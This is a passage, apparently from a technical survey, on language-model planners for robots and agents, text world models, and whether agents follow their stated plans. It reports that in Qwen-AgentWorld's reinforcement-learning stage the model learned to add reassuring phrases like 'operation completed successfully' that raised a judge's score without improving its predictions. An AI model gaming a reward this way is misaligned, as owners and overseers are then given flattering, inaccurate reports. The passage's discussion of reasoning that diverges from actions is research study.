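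Ahn and colleagues describe the resulting list of steps as an interpretable plan, but SayCan can't produce the final list in advance. The affordance score for the third step depends on the state after the second, which SayCan does not predict. Before the robot moves, the system could list only the steps that the language model rates as likely, and some of them may change once the affordance function receives new observations.

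*ProgPrompt* (2022) has a language model write a robot's plan as a short Python program. The prompt lists the robot's actions and the objects in the room, followed by example programs for other tasks. The model then writes a program for the new task, in which most lines call an action. The program can also include assertions, such as a check that the robot is close to the fridge before it opens the door, along with what to do if the check fails. Each assertion describes an expected state, but only the part that the next action depends on.

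Early planners had little way to detect that a step had failed. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2022) point out in *Inner Monologue* that SayCan and a similar system assumed that the robot completed every step. Their system adds text to the prompt as the robot works, such as whether the last skill succeeded, which objects are present, and which subgoals the robot has achieved. The model can also ask a person a question. Depending on this feedback, it repeats the step, changes the plan or carries on.

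They tested this in a simulator where a robot arm moved blocks and bowls, with random noise added to make it fail more often. When the prompt contained only the list of objects, the robot completed 38% of attempts on average over eight tasks. Adding reports of success or failure raised this to 43%, and adding a list of achieved subgoals instead raised it to 51%. The feedback came from scripts inside the simulator. A real robot has to work out from camera images whether it has succeeded, and it can get this wrong.

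### A current household robot

Tao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Pixel*, present a two-armed robot on wheels that tidies, vacuums and fetches things. Its planner is Gemini 3.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google. A request goes through the following steps:

1. The planner receives the request, the latest image from the robot's head camera and a library of seven skills.
2. It selects skills and puts them in order. If the library doesn't cover some part of the request, it rejects the whole request.
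3. The user reads or hears the plan and confirms it.
4. The software looks up a fixed instruction for the first skill and sends it to the learned policy that moves the robot.
5. About every six seconds, Gemini compares recent camera images with the skill's completion criteria.
6. Once the latest image meets all the criteria, the next skill starts. If the robot repeatedly makes no progress or Gemini detects something unsafe, the robot pauses and asks for help.

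The user can also revise the plan at any time, in which case the planner receives the unfinished part along with the new request.

Other current systems divide the work similarly. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a Google model that plans the steps, watches a video feed and retries steps that fail, while a separate model controls the robot's movements. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the model that controls the movements also breaks the planner's instructions into shorter ones. For example, it splits "Pack the rain jacket into the luggage" into steps that each take a few seconds, beginning with picking up the jacket from the wardrobe.

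### What the owner learns about the table

Suppose there is spilled pepper and a glass on the dining table, and the owner asks Pixel to vacuum up the pepper and put the vacuum away. The second and third columns below come from Pixel's skill library, with the criteria slightly reworded. The last column is an invented example of what a language model might write if the owner asked what to expect.

| Skill | Instruction to the policy | Completion criteria | Possible answer about the expected state |
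|---|---|---|---|
| Clean table | "Pick up the handheld vacuum and clean the dining table." | A clean tabletop is in view, and the vacuum no longer touches it. | "The pepper will be gone, and the glass will still be standing at the far end of the table." |
| Return vacuum | "Put the vacuum back." | The vacuum is visibly back in storage. | "The vacuum will be in its usual place, switched off." |

The completion criteria describe states but don't predict them, because Tao and colleagues wrote them in advance and they are the same whether the table is empty or covered in glasses. They are also incomplete. In the researchers' vacuuming tests, the robot got full marks only if it switched the vacuum off at the end, but the criteria for returning the vacuum don't mention this, so a vacuum still running in its holder would meet them.

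The answers in the last column are real predictions about this particular table. They mention the glass and the switch, which the owner may well care about. Pixel's planner does not produce such answers. It would be easy to ask Gemini for them, but much harder to tell whether the owner should believe them.

### What "not grounded in experience" rules out

Barker and Leonetti accept that a language model can describe the states it expects, but they object that such a prediction is "not grounded in experience", apart from any information in the prompt. Whether they are right depends on what counts as experience, and a language model may have three distinct things that could count.

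A language model is trained on descriptions of people's experience. Hu and Shu (2023), in *Language Models, Agent Models, and World Models*, note that text contains a good deal of causal knowledge, for example that water pours out of a bottle when someone pushes it over. Models sometimes need a further prompt to apply this knowledge. Izquierdo-Badiola, Canal and colleagues, in *PlanCollabNL*, use GPT-3 to choose goals for a symbolic planner, and in one of their examples its output is to clean the fridge with a mop. When the system prompts GPT-3 to check whether this makes sense, the output is that it does not.

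The model may also have current observations, such as the image of the glass. These show the scene before the robot acts, but not what its actions will do.

Finally, it may have recorded results of the agent's own actions, such as a log of what happened the last 20 times this robot vacuumed this table.

Barker and Leonetti's exception for the prompt covers current observations. They deny that the model has learned from recorded results, but they can hardly mean that it has never read about tables. This fits the contrast they draw with Somniloquy, whose predictions come from a world model trained on such results. Ahn and colleagues use "grounded" in the same way when they write that language models are not grounded because they have not observed the outcomes of their responses.

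In this sense, the claim is true of Pixel's planner. When Gemini makes a plan, it receives the names and descriptions of the skills but no information about how well they usually work. Tao and colleagues measured some of this. In 20 trials each, their single-task policies got 88% of the way through fetching a snack on average, but only 65% of the way through vacuuming the table. A planner with these figures could warn the owner that some pepper may be left. Without them, it has little basis for predicting that one skill will be less reliable than the other.

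However, the exception for the prompt is a large one, because a designer could put the robot's whole record into the prompt. The predictions would then draw on experience in the sense that Barker and Leonetti mean. *Cogito, Ergo Ludo* (Wang, Wu and Xu, 2025) describes an agent called CEL that works roughly like this in three simple puzzle games. CEL starts without knowing the rules. Every few games, a language model reads the record of a game it has just played and writes down what it can infer about the rules. These inferred rules are part of its prompt in later games. The model uses them to predict in words what the board will look like after each possible move, and it picks the move with the best predicted result.

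CEL eventually won 54% of Minesweeper games and solved 84% of puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game. An untrained version of the same model won 26% of Minesweeper games, even with the correct rules in its prompt. This comparison doesn't show that CEL's own rules were better than the real ones, because the researchers also trained CEL's weights to win more often. But when they removed the step in which the model infers rules, its success rate in Minesweeper stayed low, so the record of past games did help.

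LLM planners therefore lack grounding because of how people usually build them, and they could be built differently. Grounding a planner would be harder in a kitchen than in Minesweeper, where a few lines of text can describe the whole board. Hu and Shu argue that language is an inefficient way to represent many physical details, such as how a liquid will flow around obstacles. A written log might include the fact that a glass fell over on the ninth attempt but not the angle of the robot's arm, which would be needed for a better prediction. Dreamer's world model instead learns directly from images.

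Whether a prediction is grounded does not determine whether it is correct. A language model needs no experience with a particular robot to predict that a glass will probably break if it falls on a stone floor, while Kwon and colleagues' world model learned from driving records and still lost track of obstacles in its imagined states. Second-hand knowledge is least useful for details that depend on the particular robot and room, such as whether this arm will hit the glass while it reaches for the pepper. Experiments are needed to determine how accurately language models predict such results in practice.

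### What affordance scores and feedback leave out

SayCan's affordance function learned from recorded attempts, mostly in a simulator, so it gives the system some of the experience that the language model lacks. But it reduces each skill to a single number, the probability of success. People judged success by watching videos of the robot and deciding whether it had carried out the instruction. They could still have counted an attempt as successful if the robot knocked over a glass while picking up the sponge. A high affordance score therefore means that the robot will probably manage to pick up the sponge, but it doesn't measure the risk of knocking over the glass.

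Feedback records what happened, and the model can use it to improve the rest of the plan. But it comes after a step has finished, too late for the owner to object to that step. It is also limited to what the system checks. Pixel's monitor checks for a clean table, and Inner Monologue's success detector gives only a yes or no. Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect accidents such as spills from video, which should make feedback more complete.

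Even simple feedback can be unreliable. Hansen and Xu tested whether Gemini Robotics ER 2 could tell from video how far a robot had got with a task, on a five-level scale. It was right 57.4% of the time, more often than the other models they tested. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment when something specific happened, such as when to stop pouring coffee.

The planner's expectations can also influence what it observes. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) describes a robot agent that uses a separate object detector on camera images. If the agent queries the detector with the name of the object in the task, the detector often applies that name to whatever object stands out. An agent that expects to find a cup could then mistake a vase for one. To prevent this, the agent may use only names that the detector has already returned. It must also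 make a new observation before it declares a task finished, though it could still misinterpret that observation.

### Whether the plans work

Barker and Leonetti also write that it is "far from clear whether LLMs can actually plan". A few years ago the evidence supported this doubt. In 2022, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a benchmark that gives language models problems such as rearranging stacks of blocks and uses a program to check whether their plans work. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that even GPT-4, the best model tested, wrote a working plan only about 12% of the time.

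In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of 97% of the problems in four PlanBench datasets without any help. Not every recent model does this well. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself than as part of a system that writes PDDL for a symbolic planner.

PlanBench's block problems are also small, with at most five blocks and 16 steps. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses a much harder test. Its 360 newly generated problems cover eight domains from an international planning competition, and some include hundreds of blocks. The language models received each problem in PDDL and had to write the whole plan without tools. The program VAL checked every plan. The symbolic planners had 30 minutes per problem. In a second version, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the names of actions,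 facts and objects with random strings, which makes no difference to a symbolic planner.

| | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (symbolic planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (symbolic planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu, which won one of the competition's tracks in 2023. Some of the language models' plans were several hundred steps long. But their results varied a lot between domains. Gemini solved all 45 problems in one domain but only 16 of 45 in a domain about planetary rovers, where Scorpion Maidu solved 31. A symbolic planner returns only plans that are valid for its description, but a language model can return a plan that does not work, and the owner could not tell this from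 the text.

Every language model that could solve any problems did worse with the random names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) studied this effect by gradually renaming the facts in block problems. The share of working plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% once they had renamed everything. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed or impossible actions. Language models therefore seem to rely partly on what words usually mean. This should help them in a home, where objects have their usual names, but it could mislead them when something doesn't behave as its name suggests.

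Results from software are consistent with those from planning problems. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails at it half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on its newer tasks, which are largely about software. Work of that length requires some planning. However, a model that writes software can run its code, see what goes wrong and try something else. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, the model had to commit to every step before it saw any results, which is closer to what an owner needs from a plan stated in advance.

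Together, these results mean that general doubt about whether language models can plan is out of date. They do not show that a model can write a reliable plan for vacuuming a table, because the prompts in the PDDL problems contained every condition and effect that mattered, while a model planning in a kitchen has to guess most of them.

### A working plan with a wrong description

To check a plan, VAL starts from the initial state and computes the state after each action with the same add and delete lists that a symbolic planner uses. If the plan consists of actions $a_1$ to $a_n$, it is valid if the conditions of each action hold in the state before it and the goal *g* holds at the end:

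$$\text{pre}(a_k) \subseteq s_{k-1} \;\text{ for } k = 1, \dots, n, \qquad g \subseteq s_n$$

VAL calculates all the states in this test, so the result does not depend on any predictions the language model writes about the state after each step.

In the earlier example of the robot Tomo delivering a parcel, the fire door stays open after Tomo goes through it, according to the PDDL description. A language model writes the correct two actions, moving to the desk and putting down the parcel, but adds that the fire door will be closed afterwards, perhaps because fire doors usually close by themselves. The plan is valid because the parcel ends up on the desk and neither action depends on the door being closed. But the owner now wrongly believes that the door will be closed, and may care about the door more than the parcel.

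A mistake about a state makes a plan fail only if a later action or the goal depends on it. If the model wrongly treats the robot's gripper as empty, its plan may have the robot pick up a second parcel, and VAL will reject the plan. Mistakes about side effects usually don't make a plan fail, but an owner most needs to hear about side effects, since the owner already knows the goal.

Some strategies also work without much knowledge of the intermediate states. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often solves block problems by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks. Once all the blocks are on the table, it no longer matters how they were stacked before. A model could therefore follow this strategy correctly and still be wrong about which block was on top after the twelfth step.

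Making the model write down each state can at least improve the plan. Hu and Shu observe that language models that write only a list of actions often produce inconsistent plans, for example by moving a block that has another block on top of it. They describe a method called RAP, in which the same language model alternates between proposing an action and predicting the state that follows, which lets it compare several sequences and choose the best. The written states affect the plan because the model bases its next action on them. But the model predicts them without any contact with the environment, so a plausible mistake about the fire door could remain in every sequence it considers.

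When a PDDL description exists, a program can use it to compute the states that follow and print those instead of the language model's version. There is usually no such description for the glass on the dining table, and a mistake in the model's answer may go unnoticed until the robot has finished vacuuming.

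## Language models that predict the results of actions

A text world model is a language model that predicts, in text, what the environment will return after an action. An LLM planner could do this with only a suitable prompt, and its predictions would then be based on the text it was trained on. Researchers can also train the model on recorded interactions, which gives it the experience that Barker and Leonetti find missing in language models.

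### Predicting the next observation

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, define text world models broadly, as anything that takes a situation and a possible action and returns a text about the situation that would follow. Their definition even covers PDDL descriptions that a language model writes and a program then executes. When the language model makes the prediction itself, it draws the next observation from a probability distribution:

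$$\hat{o}_{t+1} \sim p_\theta(o_{t+1} \mid c,\, o_{0:t},\, a_{0:t})$$

Here *c* describes the environment at the start, $o_{0:t}$ are the observations so far, and $a_{0:t}$ are the actions so far, including the one whose result the model is predicting. In a text game, the last action might be "open drawer 1" and the next observation "The drawer is open. In it, you see a spoon." A planner chooses each action, and the world model predicts the next observation. Alternating between the two produces a rollout that people can read.

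The model is trained on recorded transitions, each consisting of a history, an action and the observation that followed. The loss is the same kind as Somniloquy's translation loss, but the target is the observation from the environment. If the observations are already text, no narrator is needed.

### Prompted and trained models

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest direct comparison of training and prompting. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 40,000 to 160,000 recorded interactions per environment and compared it with much larger models that received only a prompt, with either no examples or three. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the real reply exactly.

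Two other studies used less strict measures. Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLE-World*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict what a machine-learning program will print, including error messages and test scores. A language model judged whether the prediction matched the real output. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2025), in *MobileWorldBench*, asked yes-or-no questions about what a phone's screen would show after a tap or a scroll. All the figures below are for a single action or program run.

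| Environment | Metric | Best prompted model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks in text) | Exact match | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| ScienceWorld (simple experiments in text) | Exact match | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | Exact match | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop (a simulated online shop) | Exact match | 66.1% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench (calls to software tools) | Exact match | 0% | 48.9% |
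| Machine-learning programs | Match according to a judge | 41.1% | 77.9% |
| Phone screens | Correct yes-or-no answers | 79.1% | 71.4% |

Some of the advantage in the exact-match rows comes from phrasing. Without examples, GPT-5 matched only 35% of ALFWorld's replies, fewer than the much smaller GPT-4o mini did. With three examples, it matched 67%. Three examples show a model how the game's replies are worded, though they can't teach it much about how a kitchen works. Tens of thousands of recordings show the wording even better.

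The near-perfect scores in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld also depend on *c*, which gave the world model a full description of the starting state. That description can include things the agent has yet to discover, such as what is inside a closed drawer, and nobody could provide one for a household robot.

Wording matters less for MLE-World, where the judge accepted rephrased output. But its test programs belonged to the same 17 tasks as its 497,056 training programs. To check how far familiarity with the tasks alone would go, Ko and colleagues used the test score of the most similar training program as the prediction. This copied score was within 5% of the correct score in 56% of cases, compared with 78% for MLE-World and 19% for the best prompted model. A large part of MLE-World's advantage therefore comes from knowing roughly what scores a task produces, which can only be learned from experience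 with the task.

Phone screens are the exception. Training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 67.3% to 71.4%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.1% without that training, and people scored 84.4%. Most apps follow conventions that probably appear many times in a large model's general training data, so training on recordings adds less. Because phones return images rather than text, a vision-language model wrote the training descriptions and answers by comparing the screens before and after each action. People checked a sample of these after filtering and found errors in 4.7%.

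### Qwen-AgentWorld

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which the Qwen team at Alibaba published in June, applies this training on a much larger scale. Its two models have 35 billion and 397 billion parameters, and each covers seven kinds of environment: software tools, web search, computer terminals, programming projects, Android phones, websites and desktop computers. For the last three, the models work with a text listing of the screen's contents instead of an image. The team collected more than 10 million recorded interactions.

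Predicting the result of a command can take several steps of reasoning. In one example, the agent's command requests data from a web server on the same machine and passes the reply to a program that formats it. The model works out in its reasoning text that the server never started because a required piece of software is missing. It concludes that the request will fail without a message, the formatting program will receive empty input, and the terminal will show a particular error, which it then writes out as its prediction.

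Training has three stages:

1. **Continued pretraining.** The model learns to predict the replies in recorded interactions, along with specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine. Replies that mostly repeat the action teach little, so the loss counts only 5% to 10% of their tokens.
2. **Supervised fine-tuning.** The model learns from 7,094 examples to write out its reasoning before the prediction. Another language model produced three versions of each example, and a judge picked the best.
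3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model writes a prediction and earns a reward. Most of the reward comes from a language model that scores the prediction on five qualities, and a tenth comes from programs that check specific facts.

In the third stage, the model learned to add phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", which raised the judge's score without improving the prediction. The team dealt with this by using the fact-checking programs and giving the judge stricter instructions. Training a robot to describe its plans by rewarding descriptions that a judge likes would probably cause the same problem, and the robot would then give the reassuring phrases directly to its owner.

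To test the models, the team took 2,170 real replies from sessions in which leading agents worked on established benchmarks. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real reply and scored the prediction on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality. The average score runs from 0 to 100, but it is not a percentage of correct predictions.

| Model | Before this training | After this training |
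|---|---|---|
| 35 billion parameters | 47.7 | 56.4 |
| 397 billion parameters | 54.7 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 (prompted only) | 58.3 | – |

The larger model's lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much. The gains over the same models before training are better evidence, and they are largest for the small model, which has less general knowledge. Every model did worst on web search, where the best score was 37.8, because predicting search results requires knowing the facts they contain. Factual accuracy was also the weakest of the five qualities, while format and consistency were the strongest, so a false prediction can look just like a true one.

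It is unclear how much of the gain comes from experience. In a separate test, the team ran only the reinforcement learning stage, using only terminal sessions. Scores rose by 14.2 points for terminals, 11.8 for web search and 11.5 for programming projects, and these gains began within the first ten training steps. The team concludes that the model learned general facts about how environments respond. But terminal sessions contain little information about what a search engine returns, so the training probably also taught the model to use what it already knew better, or to write in a way that the judge scores highly.

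### When predictions become inputs

Most plans take more than one action. To predict the result of a whole plan, a text world model usually predicts one observation, adds it to the history, and predicts the next one from there. If each prediction is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that all *k* are correct is

$$P(\text{all correct}) = p^k$$

If errors were independent, the trained model, with 99.87% accuracy per step in ALFWorld, would have a 98.7% chance of predicting ten steps in a row correctly. The best prompted model, with 77% accuracy, would have only a 7% chance. Real errors are not independent, because a false fact stays in the history and later predictions build on it. A reply that is only worded unusually may do no harm.

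In *From Word to World*, Li and colleagues had agents complete tasks inside the trained world model, then replayed the same actions in the real environment. They divided the success rate of these replays by the agents' success rate when they worked in the real environment from the start. A ratio of 1 means that plans made in the world model work as well as plans made in the real environment. The average was 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but only 0.67 in WebShop. The world model has to invent the shop's search results, so an agent may plan to buy a product that the shop does not sell. GPT-4o's ratio rose from 0.56 to nearly 1 when the rollout started from real search results.

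The ratio also fell when an agent behaved differently from the one in the recordings. When GPT-4o had produced all the training data, the ratio for the weaker GPT-4o mini in ScienceWorld was 0.49 in one comparison. It rose to 0.81 when the same amount of data came from four different agents. A world model learns from the actions that somebody tried, so its predictions about other actions are closer to guesses. FOREWARN's recordings include failed attempts for the same reason.

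Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, keep predictions from becoming inputs. Their method, published in October, works in four steps:

1. The language model turns the history into a written state, which is a structured list of facts.
2. It receives this list and all the planned actions, and writes down in one go which facts each action changes.
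3. An ordinary program applies these edits to the list and leaves every other fact as it was.
4. The language model turns the edited list into the observation that the agent would receive.

If $\hat{Z}_t$ is the written state at the start and $\hat{\Delta}_{1:i}$ are the edits for the first *i* actions, the state after action *i* is

$$\tilde{Z}_{t+i} = \text{Apply}(\hat{Z}_t,\, \hat{\Delta}_{1:i})$$

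This resembles the add and delete lists of a symbolic planner, except that the language model writes the changes for each case instead of looking them up in a fixed description. An early mistake can still affect later changes, because the model writes them one after another in the same output. But the model never has to restate the whole situation, which is when it tends to leave out facts.

In ScienceWorld, Wang and colleagues scored how well the facts in the predicted observation agreed with those in the real one, on a scale of 0 to 100:

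| Method | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, prompted only | 82.1 | 79.2 | 68.2 |
| Trained, one step at a time from the history | 94.5 | 84.7 | 73.7 |
| Trained, straight to the final observation | 97.0 | 91.2 | 79.6 |
| Trained, written state, one step at a time | 93.3 | 88.6 | 85.4 |
| Trained, written state with edits | 96.4 | 92.5 | 89.4 |

At ten steps, most of the improvement over the ordinary method comes from having a written state, and the edits add another four points. This division is approximate because the training also differed between the methods. Over short distances, a written state is a disadvantage. In Jericho, a collection of text adventures, predicting from the full history matched the real text better for the first five steps, and the edits were ahead only from ten steps onwards.

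Wang and colleagues also added a false fact, an extra loss of $5,000 a week, to the written state of a simulated company and measured how much worse the forecasts became. The forecasts worsened by an average of 11.1 points when the model fed its predictions back in and by 1.7 points with the edits.

This is good news for forecasting, but less clearly so for plan verbalisation. If adding a weekly loss of $5,000 to the written state hardly changes the forecast, the forecast does not fully depend on the written state. A manager who reads that state to find out why the model expects a certain result could be misled.

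For an owner, the list of edits is still the most convenient output of any system so far. It pairs each planned action with the changes the model predicts, so a line such as "the glass is now on the floor" would appear next to the action that causes it.

### Whether better prediction makes a better agent

Many researchers train agents to predict observations, hoping they will also act better. In *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in September by also training agents on wrong predictions. They trained three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward. The first earned more the closer its prediction came to the real next observation. The second was rewarded for matching a real observation from an unrelated moment, and the third was rewarded by coin flip. The table shows the results in ALFWorld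 when the agent could choose from a list of possible actions.

| Reward during training | Correct predictions | Tasks completed in one attempt | Tasks completed at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| Matching the real observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Matching an unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

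The agent that learned wrong predictions predicted the next observation correctly only half as often as the agent that learned correct ones, but it completed nearly as many tasks. Without the list of possible actions, it completed more tasks than the other agent (14.5% against 9.0%). When the list was available and the agents had a single attempt, correct observations helped somewhat, but most of the improvement had another cause.

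Che and colleagues found that all the trained agents compared more options before acting and got stuck less often than the untrained agent. The untrained agent spent 25% of its steps in repetitive loops, and the trained ones spent 2% to 3%.

The untrained agent was also unusually weak. In 63% of its steps, it produced no action that the game could carry out, so almost any training that changed its behavior could have helped. A stronger agent makes fewer such mistakes and might benefit more from accurate predictions.

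Results from other groups do not settle this. In *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) added observation prediction to ordinary reinforcement learning. The success rate of a 7-billion-parameter agent rose from 77.6% to 80.6% in ALFWorld and from 66.5% to 70.5% in WebShop. Both versions of the agent practised the tasks, so better habits are a less likely explanation for the gain. But comparing training with and without the prediction loss can't show whether the observations had to be correct.

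The Qwen team reports that prediction training raised an agent's score on a set of terminal tasks from 33.3% to 39.6%. The accuracy of the predictions in the agent's reasoning also rose, from 69.9% to 78.3%. The two improvements may be connected, but Che and colleagues' results show that they need not be.

A simulator can even be useful because it is inaccurate. In another experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld*, agents practised on a simulated search engine whose result pages deliberately left out the full answer. These agents learned to open pages and read them, so they later scored 50.3 on a real search benchmark, compared with 45.6 for agents that had practised on a live search engine.

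An agent's success is therefore poor evidence that its stated predictions are right. In one of Che and colleagues' examples, an agent has to heat an apple. It predicts in its reasoning that the microwave won't work, but it puts the apple in anyway, and the apple gets hot. An owner who had read the prediction would have expected the plan to fail.

### What still separates text from latent states

Training on recorded transitions grounds a language model's predictions, so Barker and Leonetti's objection applies only to language models without such training. The predictions can still be wrong, as most were for FOREWARN's language model without a world model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a language model can learn either to choose actions or to predict their results from the same recordings, depending on the order of actions and results in the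 text.

*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with latent prediction. The language model turns the description of a state into a vector, a small network predicts the next vector, and a program looks up the known state whose vector is closest. The output is readable because it is the stored description of that state. The lookup also limits how much errors grow. In a domain about delivering packages, the correct next state ranked first 69% of the time when the network continued from the looked-up state, and 40% when it continued from its own raw prediction.

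However, the program can return only states already on its list. In domains new to the network, its top five predictions included the correct state 6.6% of the time, compared with 3.9% by chance.

Meta's Vision Language World Model, from September 2025, predicts changes of state from video and describes them in language. Videos that show the results of actions are plentiful. But if the videos show people at work, the predictions reflect what human hands can do, and a robot with a gripper may get a different result from the same steps.

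A more lasting difference is in what text can express. For phones, it helps that text can leave out details. When an agent scrolls through a news app, no model can predict the exact headlines and pictures that will appear, but a model can easily predict that there will be more articles, which is usually all the agent needs to know. Li and colleagues found that their text predictions raised an agent's success rate on Android tasks from 46.9% to 54.3%.

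Details missing from a text description may determine the result of a robot's action. "The glass is near the edge of the table" is true whether the glass is two centimetres from the edge or eight, but the robot's elbow may hit it in only one of those positions. If that sentence is the input to the next prediction, the exact distance is lost for the rest of the rollout. Information about how firmly the gripper holds a glass can be lost in the same way.

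The text could include exact positions and forces, but then the owner would have to read a list of numbers again. Language models also have trouble with such lists. MobileWorldBench found that a vision-language model often misread a tap when its position was given as coordinates, so it used a marker drawn on the screenshot instead.

This problem arises when text is the model's only record of the situation. A Semantic World Model answers in words but receives a camera image, so it can predict whether two blocks will touch. It gets no new image after its prediction, so it cannot use that prediction as the starting point for another. A latent state can carry positions and contacts from one imagined step to the next, as long as training preserves them, but the owner then needs a translator to learn about the glass. An agent that works in a terminal or a text game avoids this choice because the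 environment's replies are already text.

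## Whether the agent does what it said

Even a faithful translation of an accurate forecast will mislead the owner if the agent then does something else. How likely that is depends on how the agent chooses its actions. A Dreamer agent makes a new choice at each step, some robots commit to a short sequence of movements, and a language model's written plan becomes part of the input for its next step.

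### A rollout forecasts the agent's own behaviour

The latent plan of a Dreamer agent is only a forecast of its own behaviour. That forecast can fail even if the world model and the translator are perfect, because Somniloquy's policy draws each action at random from a probability distribution and may draw different ones when the agent really acts. Suppose that at every step it gives one action a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. The chance that the rollout and the real run contain the same action at one step is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and the chance that they agree at all 16 steps is

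$$0.82^{16} \approx 0.04$$

Many of these differences will be too small to change the description, but one different choice can take the agent somewhere else entirely. The designer can remove this source of mismatch by making the policy take its most probable action every time, in both the rollout and the real run.

New images are a more lasting cause of departures from the announced plan. If the camera shows a glass where the world model had imagined a bare table, the policy may move the glass before it wipes, and Dreamer doesn't compare this new course with the announced one. A designer could have the agent translate a new rollout every few steps and alert the owner when the description changes. PlaNet would need this even more, since each new search can switch to a very different plan with almost the same predicted reward.

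Somniloquy's evaluation does not show how often an agent departs from its stated plan. Barker and Leonetti translate a 16-step plan and then "execute the plan in the environment". This probably means that the simulator receives the 16 planned actions in order, whatever the new images show. If so, the agent always follows its plan, and the BLEU scores measure only translation and prediction. If the policy chose a new action at each step, departures from the plan would lower the scores, but nobody could tell them apart from other errors.

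A direct test would run the agent twice for each plan from the same starting point, once replaying the planned actions and once letting the policy choose freely. The narrator would describe both runs without involving the translator, so any difference between the descriptions would come from the agent's choices or from chance in the environment.

### Committing to a block of actions

A robot that carries out a whole action chunk without looking again keeps to its plan by construction. According to Wu and colleagues, FOREWARN's robot executes the chosen actions open-loop, so new images do not change them. When FOREWARN narrates that the robot will grasp the cup by the handle, the robot will at least make the movements that the narration is based on.

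The sentence is guaranteed to hold only until the chunk ends and the policy proposes new actions. The guarantee also covers only the arm's movements, so if the cup slips, the arm carries on as if it were still holding it. With longer chunks, the owner could rely on each sentence for longer, but the robot would also go longer without being able to react, which is dangerous if somebody might reach across the table.

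### When written reasoning settles the action

A language model usually writes its reasoning before it acts, and the text helps determine what it does next. A translation of Dreamer's rollout into words doesn't affect what the agent does. But a language model could also choose an action early and then write reasoning that justifies the choice without affecting it.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, looked for the point in an agent's reasoning at which it chooses a move. Their agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal on a 9-by-9 grid. It wrote out its reasoning before each move. The researchers cut the reasoning short at 98,310 points across 1,276 decisions, made the model choose a direction immediately, and recorded the probability it gave each of the four directions.

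In the first tenth of the reasoning, the direction the agent eventually took had an average probability of 0.35, not far above the 0.25 of a random guess. By the final quarter, this had risen to 0.92. The preferred direction changed six times on average and typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the text explicitly committed to a direction, the preference had settled before the commitment, by a median of 523 tokens.

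Written reasoning can still determine an action without naming it. Once the model has written that the key is two cells to the left and nothing is in the way, "left" is the obvious choice. When Okcu and colleagues moved partial reasoning from one decision into another, the forced action followed the transplanted text. So the reasoning does affect the action, although the model often makes the choice well before stating it.

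An agent can assess its situation correctly and still act badly. In three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe, the agent walked into a wall. When they asked the model separately about the same situation, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

### Robots that write before they move

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and an instruction into robot movements. Some of these models first write out their reasoning in a short text. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested how far the movements depend on that text by changing which objects it names. They used DeepThinkVLA, a 2.9-billion-parameter model that writes new reasoning every ten simulation steps.

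In one of their examples, the instruction "turn on the stove" becomes "turn on the cream cheese box". They could make the same swap in the instruction, in the written reasoning or in both. They ran each combination 600 times on ten tabletop tasks:

| Instruction | Written reasoning | Drop in success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Wrong object | 20.8 |
| Wrong object | Generated from the wrong instruction | 85.8 |
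| Wrong object | Correct | 38.0 |

Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost with the wrong instruction, and it helped on all ten tasks, so the movements depend on the text. They also depend directly on the instruction, since 38 points were still missing. Trinh and colleagues had predicted that only 5 to 15 points would remain missing, so the movements depended on the text less than they expected.

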